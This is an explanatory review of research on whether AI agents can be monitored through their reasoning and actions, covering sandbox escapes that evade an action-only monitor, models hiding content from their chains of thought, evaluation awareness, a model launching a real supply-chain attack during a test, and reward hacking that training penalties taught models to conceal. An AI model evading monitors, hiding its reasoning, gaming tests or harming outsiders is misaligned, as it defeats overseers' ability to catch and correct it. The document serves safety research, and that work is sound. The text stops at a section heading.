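The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor reading their chains of thought would have had a good chance of catching them. UK AISI has been testing how far this still holds for newer models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected when the institute published *Loss of Oversight* in May. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

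The study uses "monitorability" more narrowly than UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), to mean whether monitors can catch an agent when it does something undesirable. The results are therefore more relevant to catching misbehaviour than to explaining it afterwards.

### Solving problems without writing anything down

A no-CoT time horizon measures how hard a problem a model can solve without written reasoning. It adapts the method of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR rated models by how long human experts take to do the tasks the models can complete. Researchers collect problems of varying difficulty and estimate how long a skilled person would need for each. They make the model answer immediately and fit a curve relating its success rate to those times. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

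A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as problems get harder. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of b. Suppose that b is 1, a value chosen only for illustration. A model with a 40-minute horizon would then solve 80 percent of ten-minute problems and 20 percent of 160-minute ones. With a six-minute horizon, it would solve about 38 percent and 4 percent.

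UK AISI's estimates were close to those two horizons. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved problems that would take a student strong at competition mathematics about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier solved only problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes. That is a 6.7-fold increase, or about 2.7 doublings. Both times are rough, but even if the true values were 30 and 7 minutes, the horizon would still have doubled twice.

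Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and that horizons had been doubling about every nine months. At that pace, 2.7 doublings would take about two years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, a little over eight months after Greenblatt's post appeared in late December 2025. Greenblatt's trend would have put the best model at about 6.6 minutes by then, close to what UK AISI measured for the best model before Astra. It would not have reached 40 minutes until the middle of 2028.

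The comparison between the two studies is only rough, because they may have used different problems and different ways of estimating human times. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American competition for students who have done well in an earlier round. He thought the results were roughly reasonable. If UK AISI's estimates were twice as long as his for the same problems, the apparent jump would shrink by one doubling. The comparison within UK AISI's own test is more reliable, because an error that multiplied every human time by the same factor would leave the ratio of 40 to 6 unchanged.

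Still, only one model, Astra, has shown the jump. If a feature particular to Astra's design caused it, other models may not show a similar jump unless their developers copy that feature. METR also cautions that time horizons depend on the kind of task and the skill of the people used for comparison, and that long horizons are difficult to measure.

A model that solves a problem without writing anything down also hasn't necessarily done 40 minutes of hidden deliberation just because the problem would take a student that long. The student makes false starts, checks arithmetic and tries to remember a theorem, while a model may recognise the type of problem at once. But some of the hidden work clearly involves several dependent steps. For an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt generated 3,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each.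 In one, the model has to multiply −35 by 23, divide by 30 and round down, multiply by −68, subtract the result from −65, and subtract that from the sum of 77 and 56. Each step needs the previous answer, and a model that writes nothing has to hold all the intermediate results in its activations.

The same post also reports tests on 907 mostly easy competition problems, about 600 from an American middle school contest and about 300 from relatively obscure Hungarian high school contests. Recent models solved more of them without written reasoning when the prompt repeated the problem several times or added meaningless filler. The extra tokens give the model more places to compute in parallel, but do not increase the number of layers it can use in sequence. A monitor could therefore read all of the text without learning anything about the computation that the extra tokens made possible.

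A horizon is the problem length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, and an agent planning something it must not get wrong would need to be much more reliable. On the illustrative curve, a model with a 40-minute horizon reaches 90 percent reliability only on problems of about four and a half minutes, and a model with a six-minute horizon only on problems of 40 seconds. Planning to deceive an overseer is also different from competition mathematics, so there is no reason to expect the two horizons to match. An agent has to guess what its monitor can see and adjust when a tool fails, and it may be much better or worse at this than at algebra.

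A short horizon would also be less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that has to write out its reasoning may still omit what matters to an overseer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such failures in models with up to 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The study examined harmless behaviours and scored whether the written reasoning revealed the factors that most influenced the model. By its own account, its definition of an influential factor is vague, and a model could get a perfect score by calling everything influential. Even so, the result weakens the argument that monitoring is reliable on hard tasks because they require written reasoning.

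### Controlling what the chain of thought contains

An agent that must reason in text could still hide its intentions if it could choose what the text includes. CoT controllability is how well a model can obey instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. The problems include science questions, programming and the use of software tools. A model might have to solve one while reasoning only in lowercase letters, avoiding certain relevant words, or adding a given word to every sentence.

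OpenAI tested 13 models and scored each by the share of its chains of thought that followed the instruction. The scores ran from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it, so they had not misunderstood it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI also used an automated search to find prompts that made models more controllable, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

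Bigger models had somewhat better control, though the benefit tapered off. Longer reasoning and further training both seemed to reduce control. In one small open model trained on mathematics, the score fell more than tenfold during training. These declines were encouraging because developers were making models reason longer and training them more.

OpenAI called the overall result reassuring, arguing that a model that cannot keep its reasoning in lowercase when asked will probably also fail to keep a secret plan out of it. But OpenAI acknowledged that following a user's formatting rule is only a proxy for hiding the model's own goal, and that nobody understood why the scores were so low. It therefore proposed the test as an early warning and began reporting controllability for its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

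The warning has now come, at least in part. Taylor and his colleagues found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, but still had difficulty doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. One reason may be that rare lapses add up. If a model follows the instruction in 99.9 percent of its sentences and its lapses are independent, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 sentences without a mistake, but only a 14 percent chance over 2,000 sentences, or about 30,000 words.

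The same arithmetic makes low scores on CoT-Control less reassuring. Suppose a chain of thought counts as compliant only if every sentence follows the instruction. A model that reasons for 200 sentences and scores 15.4 percent would be following it in about 99 percent of them. An agent hiding a plan might not need to control its whole chain of thought. If only ten sentences in 2,000 would touch on the plan, 99.9 percent reliability per sentence would let it control all ten about 99 times in 100. Concealment may therefore require less sustained control than a rule that applies to every sentence, such as writing in lowercase.

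Leaving an idea out of the written reasoning can be harder than avoiding a word. If the idea is part of the solution, the model has to carry it in activations or find an innocent way to express it. A longer no-CoT horizon probably makes this easier, because the model can do more without writing. UK AISI measured no-CoT reasoning and control over the CoT separately, so its results don't show how well a model can combine them during a long task.

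These findings all concern models explicitly instructed to control their reasoning. UK AISI gave no figures for how often models do so in actual use. A chain of thought can also become less informative without deliberate control, for example if the model writes less. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI reported a marked fall in how well monitors could read Astra's reasoning.

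### Detecting an escape from actions alone

If an agent's written reasoning becomes unhelpful, a monitor can still read its actions. UK AISI tested how useful this is by telling models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. A monitor read the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

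UK AISI's rates exclude runs in which a model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, 1,000 runs there would include 360 attempts. About 162 of those attempts, or 16 percent of all runs, would be escapes that the monitor missed. An earlier model that never refused and had a rate of 15 percent would have produced almost as many, about 150.

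The 45 percent figure, which excludes refusals, is the better measure of whether a monitor would stop a determined agent, because refusals do not test the monitor. An estimate of how often agents will escape has to include refusals, and also depends on how often agents try without being told to. Excluding refusals could still distort the 45 percent figure, because the runs in which Mythos 5.2 agreed to try may differ from those in which it refused. For example, it may have agreed when it was more convinced that the exercise was harmless, and it might then have been less careful to avoid notice.

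The result also combines two abilities, escaping the sandbox and avoiding detection by the monitor. Suppose an older model escapes in 30 percent of its attempts and a newer one in 90 percent, and the monitor misses half of each model's escapes. The rates of unnoticed escape would be 15 and 45 percent, even though the newer model is no better at hiding. A rise from under 15 to 45 percent therefore shows that the sandbox and monitor together offer less protection. To find out whether agents have become stealthier, one would have to compare the share of successful escapes that the monitor missed.

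The newest model in the study, which UK AISI calls DERWENT and whose developer it has not disclosed, escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts. That is well below the rate for Mythos 5.2 but more than twice the highest rate among earlier models. So the ability doesn't rise with every new model, though two recent results above the old range make it less likely that the Mythos 5.2 result was a fluke.

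The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex series of actions, presumably because more steps leave more evidence. This suggests that tighter sandboxes stop some agents outright and force the rest to do things that a monitor can recognise. The 45 percent figure therefore should not be applied to well-protected systems. But a more capable agent might find a shorter route, which would leave the monitor with less evidence.

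Reading the reasoning as well would probably have helped. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared monitors on two small looped models from the Ouro family. Monitors that saw only actions did much worse than those that read the chain of thought, either alone or with everything else. How much actions reveal can also change with the model's design. On one task, when the researchers doubled the number of loops from four to eight, the action-only score fell from 93 to 32 percent for the smaller model but rose from 96 to 99 percent for the larger one. An action-only monitor's success on one model may therefore be weak evidence that it will work on another.

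### When models suspect that someone is watching

The three tests above all depend on instructions, and a model may behave differently when it knows or guesses that it is being tested. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching.

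A model can notice a test without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, discusses a measure that tries to separate the two. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading activations examine transcripts of Mythos 5.2, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The 43 percent figure is lower than UK AISI's 96 percent partly because its criterion is stricter, but the tests also differ.

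The essay mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. Researchers can know that a choice was connected to the model's suspicion of a test without knowing whether it would have behaved better or worse without that suspicion. To find out, they could run the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test and compare the results. If the model behaved the same in both, even very high awareness would do little harm to the test.

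A model may behave better in a test because it thinks someone is watching, in which case the test would understate the danger. It may also take risks because it believes that nothing in the test is real. UK AISI encountered the second problem in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a real supply-chain attack during one of the institute's hacking tests. The attack targeted people who had nothing to do with the task and would have reached them through software they relied on.

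Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads "these people are simulated" may treat an attack as harmless, even if the model had no good reason for that claim.

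This makes it harder to dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying the model knew it was a test. Järviniemi and his colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 was wrong about its surroundings and acted on the mistake.

The different kinds of evidence support different conclusions:

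| Finding | What prompted the behaviour | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's 40-minute horizon | A requirement to answer without working | Astra can do fairly hard mathematics without writing | Whether agents can plan misconduct this way |
| Better control of reasoning | Instructions to leave something out | Recent models can conceal more than earlier ones | How often they do so unprompted |
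| Unnoticed escapes | Instructions to escape | An action-only monitor can miss a capable agent in a weak sandbox | How often agents would try |
| Less reasoning under observation | A notice that a monitor was present | Announcing a monitor can reduce the evidence it gets | Whether the missing text would have revealed anything |
| Mythos 5's attack | A hacking task that did not involve its targets | Agents can harm outsiders without instructions to do so | How common this is in ordinary use |

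An instructed test is most conclusive when the model fails. If a monitor always catches an agent that is trying as hard as it can to escape, the monitor will probably also catch the same agent acting on its own. This assumes that the agent really tried, and a model that suspects a test might hold back. When the model succeeds, the test shows that concealment is possible, and the risk depends on how often agents attempt it.

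If agents tried to escape in only one of every 10,000 runs and 45 percent of those attempts succeeded unnoticed, a company with a million runs would miss 45 escapes. Nobody has measured how often agents try to escape during ordinary work. The 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused a direct order is not a sound basis for estimating that rate, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were given no such order.

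UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. It expects that monitors that rely only on actions or written reasoning may reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour in future.

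## How training changes what models write down

Training can make a chain of thought less informative in two ways, both of which can happen unintentionally. The model may become able to do more without writing out its reasoning, or it may learn to leave out whatever lowers its reward. OpenAI has studied the general causes, and Google has described a training run in which a misdirected penalty taught a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

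### Four influences on written reasoning

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching the network to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and rewards make the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. Developers also choose the architecture, or how the network's layers are arranged, and may train a new model partly on text that earlier models wrote.

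OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined all four influences. It measured CoT controllability and no-CoT capability (how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning) as proxies for monitorability. UK AISI also tracks both. The explanations in the last column below are plausible guesses, not findings of the study.

| Influence | What rose | Possible explanation |
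|---|---|---|
| Pretraining that improves prediction | No-CoT capability | Predicting text often means producing an answer without the working |
| Some changes of architecture | No-CoT capability | The network can do more computation before each token |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability, in some cases | Obedience may spread from answers to reasoning |
| Model-generated data | Controllability, in some cases | Earlier models' text may contain reasoning written to order |

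OpenAI's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it supports a forecast that monitorability will decline, but not how quickly. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales toward more intelligent systems. This conclusion is inconvenient for OpenAI because it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

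The result for reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the CoT-Control tests from March, in which OpenAI found that further training reduced controllability. Both results could be right if the effect depends on the training tasks. Training on mathematics rewards whatever reasoning reaches the answer, while training on detailed instructions might reward a model for controlling everything it writes. If so, developers have some influence over controllability through the tasks they choose.

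Controllability has not risen steadily from one generation of models to the next, either. Cheng pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (October 2026) that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had stronger control over its reasoning than any then-current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Why better prediction means less writing

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a passage of n tokens, it is

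perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

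Some tokens are hard to predict without reasoning. Take the sentence "The train left at 14:50 and the journey took 95 minutes, so it arrived at 16:25." The writer did the sum but left out the working. A model that cannot do the sum might give each of twenty plausible times a probability of 5 percent, while a model that can do it within its forward passes might give the right time a probability of 90 percent. Pretraining favours the second model and gives it no chance to write out the working first. Human writing is full of conclusions stated without working, from chess moves to medical diagnoses, so learning to predict it is partly practice in reasoning without writing the steps down.

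The evidence fits this account. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, December 5, 2026) collected results showing that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with how capable the models developers later build from them are without chain of thought (no-CoT). Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, across 43 benchmarks, no-CoT time horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019, a period in which pretraining also improved greatly.

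Better prediction may not explain the correlation, because models that predict better are often also larger and deeper, and extra layers allow more steps of reasoning before each token. Training networks of identical depth on different amounts of text could separate the effect of prediction from that of depth. The distinction may matter little to an overseer, since developers tend to increase size and training data together, but it matters much more to anyone who wants to use perplexity to control what AI can do.

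### Limiting AI progress by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. He is also an author of the company's study of what affects monitorability.

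If the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning holds, such a limit would also slow the growth of reasoning that monitors cannot read. The same link would make each limit harder to pass safely, because a model beyond it would probably reveal less in its chain of thought. A company could not rely on reading the reasoning just because that had worked for the previous model. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how the perplexity of its base models relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. The parties to an agreement could then use those curves to estimate how much unwritten reasoning a given limit would permit.

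The estimate would be rough, because perplexity is an average over all kinds of text. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, perhaps only five depend on a calculation like the train's arrival time. If the probability a model gave those five tokens rose from 5 to 90 percent and the rest stayed the same, its perplexity would fall by only about 1.4 percent. draganover also notes that better architectures can increase no-CoT ability further, so two models with the same perplexity could differ in how much they can do without writing out their reasoning.

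A limit on perplexity could also shift effort to other kinds of training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. A limit might therefore slow the growth of unwritten reasoning while making the written reasoning easier for the model to manipulate. This is a reason to measure both effects under any such agreement, but not to reject a limit.

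### How a penalty teaches concealment

Pretraining reduces how much a model has to write. Penalties can also change what it writes, as OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work.

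The researchers first watched OpenAI's most advanced model at the time as it trained to write code that passed a set of tests. The model discovered two tricks that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that caused the tests to be skipped. A simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers could check how many uses a monitor had caught. A monitor that read only the model's actions and outputs caught 60 percent, and the same monitor caught 95 percent when it also read the chain of thought. The monitor ran on GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was watching.

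Baker and colleagues tested making the monitor's verdict part of the reward. They trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests but was instructed not to. Without the monitor in the reward, hacking became more common during training, but the model wrote about it so openly that a monitor caught nearly all of it. With the monitor in the reward, the model at first became more capable and hacked no more than before. With further training, it continued to hack at a significant rate, but its reasoning looked harmless.

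This can happen without any plan to deceive:

1. The model attempts each task many times, and its reasoning varies. Some attempts solve the problem honestly, some hack and mention it, and a few hack without mentioning it.
2. Every hack that passes the tests earns the reward for success. The penalty applies only when the monitor finds the hack in the reasoning.
3. Training makes everything the model wrote in its best-rewarded attempts more likely, including the reasoning. Silent hacks therefore gain on open ones.
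4. The next round of attempts contains more silent hacks, and the process repeats.

Suppose there are nine open hacks for every silent one at the start, and each round of training doubles the ratio of silent to open hacks. After three rounds there are eight silent hacks for every nine open ones, so 47 percent of hacks are silent.

Penalizing a model for writing about hacking can also reduce the hacking itself. A model that has just written "let me skip some of the tests" is more likely to skip them, so discouraging the thought may lead it to an honest solution. That would explain the good early results. Whether the penalty reduces hacking or hides it probably depends on how hard the honest solution is. If a task has no honest solution, as was often the case in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, training can only reward the model for hacking without writing about it.

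### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google disclosed a similar incident in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes. The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

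During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who tracked only the words would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

As a rough calculation, if there were 1,000 hacks at the start of training, 112 of them silent, and the total grew by the same 26 percent as the telltale features, there would be 1,260 hacks by the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Hacking vocabulary fell by much more than that, so the model probably also used fewer incriminating words when its reasoning still revealed a hack. This change in wording would impair a monitor that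 searches for keywords more than one that interprets the meaning of the reasoning.

In a similar run after Google had stopped the penalty from seeing the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the difference between the runs, although two small runs can also differ by chance. Chance is less likely because the result agrees with Baker and colleagues' experiment. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

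At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. The more serious problem was that its chain of thought became less useful for judging whether its work was honest. A chain of thought that mentions no hacks is fairly good evidence of honest work if the model is known to mention 89 percent of them, but much weaker evidence at 64 percent. An overseer would not know that the rate had fallen without an independent way to find hacks.

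### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers have repeatedly failed to take the obvious precaution of hiding the chain of thought from whatever computes the reward. In some reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the AI graders that helped set the rewards could see the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitorability. The review adds that Anthropic made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

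It is not obvious why these accidents did so much less harm than Google's, but a likely reason is the purpose of the grading. If a grader is judging the quality of an answer and just happens to see the reasoning, openly mentioning a shortcut may rarely affect the score. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so mentioning one directly reduced the reward. The damage may also have been too subtle for OpenAI's tests to detect.

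Rewarding a model for its final output can make its reasoning less candid, even when graders never see that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. And because a model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, innocent-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a countermeasure for each.

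Baker and colleagues point to an even more indirect route. They used their monitor to find flaws in training tasks, which OpenAI then fixed. If developers fix only the flaws that appear in a model's written reasoning, the remaining hacks will be ones the model uses without writing about them, and training will favour those. The researchers had found no evidence of this effect, but it would be hard to notice because the monitor misses these hacks.

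### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to tell what the model is doing. Neither property guarantees the other. An agent might write that it is skipping a test to save time when the real cause is something else in its training. That reasoning is unfaithful about the motive, but a monitor can still learn from it that the agent is skipping the test. Conversely, a completely faithful proof may be useless to a monitor that cannot follow the mathematics.

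In one study from *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model look for security flaws in computer code. They found a pattern in the model's activations that went with identifying a flaw, and removed it. The model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step of identifying a flaw reflected something the model used to reach its verdict.

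Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was right. These judges saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, yet gave the right verdict only 42 percent of the time. Always answering "correct" would have scored 53 percent. Across three models under test, the judges labelled only four of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. In one of the 34, the model claimed that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program set aside too little memory for it. The claim is false because the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the same null character. All three judges accepted it, but two human experts did not.

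The other study gave models factual questions with a hint that appeared to come from an authority. A monitor correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing, and the monitor's success did not show that the reasoning was faithful. Seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change in answers.

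Whether overseers need faithful reasoning depends on their task. To stop an agent from deleting records, they only need to see that it is about to do so, and a false explanation of its motive does little harm. After an incident, investigators want to know why the agent acted so that they can predict what it would do in other circumstances. They need faithful reasoning for that, and faithfulness is much harder to verify.

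### Tasks that require written reasoning

Several results, most of them from older models, suggest that developers can slow the decline. In the earliest, which METR (2025) described in August 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. They distinguished reasoning that the model uses to reach an answer from reasoning that only justifies the answer afterwards. Emmons and colleagues also argued, as Li and colleagues note, that monitoring an agent in use depends more on monitorability than on faithfulness.

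In one experiment, a model had to solve a difficult question in biology, chemistry or physics while making its reasoning appear to be about one of the other two subjects. A second model read the reasoning and looked for signs of the real subject. Without help, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed to hide the real subject from the second model, because a model more or less has to write about chemistry to solve a hard chemistry problem in writing.

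The principle probably still holds in 2026, but it covers fewer tasks. Recent models still have trouble controlling very long reasoning. But after the jump in Astra's no-CoT time horizon, newer models may be able to answer many questions without the written reasoning that a 2025 model needed. For those questions, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a 2026 model could disguise its reasoning.

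### Longer reasoning and smaller models

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) measures monitorability more broadly, using 13 new evaluations of three types. Some change the agent's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell why the agent's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property that researchers can verify, such as whether the model cheated.

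OpenAI scored the results with g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the scoring code and most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can run the same tests.

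The results were mostly encouraging. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and those that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. During two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. There were exceptions, including very low scores on a test of whether monitors can spot models telling people what they want to hear.

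OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. It found that a small model reasoning at length could nearly match the ability of a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability a monitorability tax. This evidence is weaker, since OpenAI trained each size only once and the medium-sized model did not fit the pattern.

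The general finding that leading models are fairly monitorable no longer describes the newest ones well. On OpenAI's standard evaluations, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI warned in 2025 that much larger-scale reinforcement learning might reduce monitorability, though the decline in Astra could have other causes, including its architecture. Running a smaller model for longer may well remain sound advice, but it helps only where the smaller model can do the job. The companies that most want a leading model probably want it for work that smaller ones cannot do.

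OpenAI's follow-up questions may prove more durable. After a model has finished, an overseer can ask it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and read the reasoning behind its reply. This improved monitorability, and repeating the question improved it further. Reading only the replies helped less, so the models admitted more in their reasoning than they told the user. The method suits investigations because overseers don't have to use it until something looks wrong. But it requires running the model again, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not do with the model responsible for most of it.

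### Training models to be monitorable

Developers could train the chain of thought to be informative, as well as protect it from harmful pressure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for such training. It should improve even the least informative reasoning, not just the average. It should also preserve useful abilities without arbitrarily changing behaviour, and it should not make the model better at manipulating its reasoning to evade monitors.

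Their method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The method then compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the sampled chains:

reward = (1 / length of output) × ln [ p(output, given its own reasoning) / average p(output, given each sampled reasoning) ]

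Suppose there are four chains of thought, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the ratio of 0.8 to the average is 3.2, and the reward is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.16. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero, because the reasoning would have made no difference. To meet the first requirement, the method concentrates on the least informative chains.

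A model could cheat by giving words private meanings, for example by beginning with "perhaps" whenever it was about to hack. The model could then predict its output easily, but a monitor could not. The method therefore penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. It also uses no monitor during training, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor overlooks. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee the third requirement. In the one test whose result they describe, they found no meaningful increase in controllability after accounting for the length of the reasoning.

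Researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to write less when reasoning, which lowered its monitorability on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale of 0 to 4. Their method then recovered 56 percent of the loss while keeping 80 percent of the savings in length. It recovered less on questions unlike those in its training: 42 percent of the loss on a broad test of knowledge and 24 percent on competition mathematics.

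Another of their experiments partly reversed the kind of concealment that Baker and colleagues had produced. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor, and then applied their method:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that solved the task honestly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
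| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest work that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would have missed about 851 cases of cheating before the training and 167 after it. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less rather than from more candid reasoning, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cases. The training helped substantially, but an overseer could not safely rely on it alone.

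These results show that training can restore some of what it takes away, at least in two open models well behind the current frontier. They don't show that it would work on a model like Astra. The basic idea also has a limitation that may matter more as models improve. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had earlier shown that a monitor can succeed only if the reasoning carries information about the output, but that this is not enough, because the monitor may be unable to extract it. A chain of thought could specify exactly what code the model is about to write, and the monitor might still not see that the code cheats.

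A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning could also learn to add text that predicts its answer but plays no part in producing it. Anwar and colleagues found that their training made the written reasoning matter more to the final answer, which is some evidence against this. Checking this in a more capable model would require altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

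## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning inside the network

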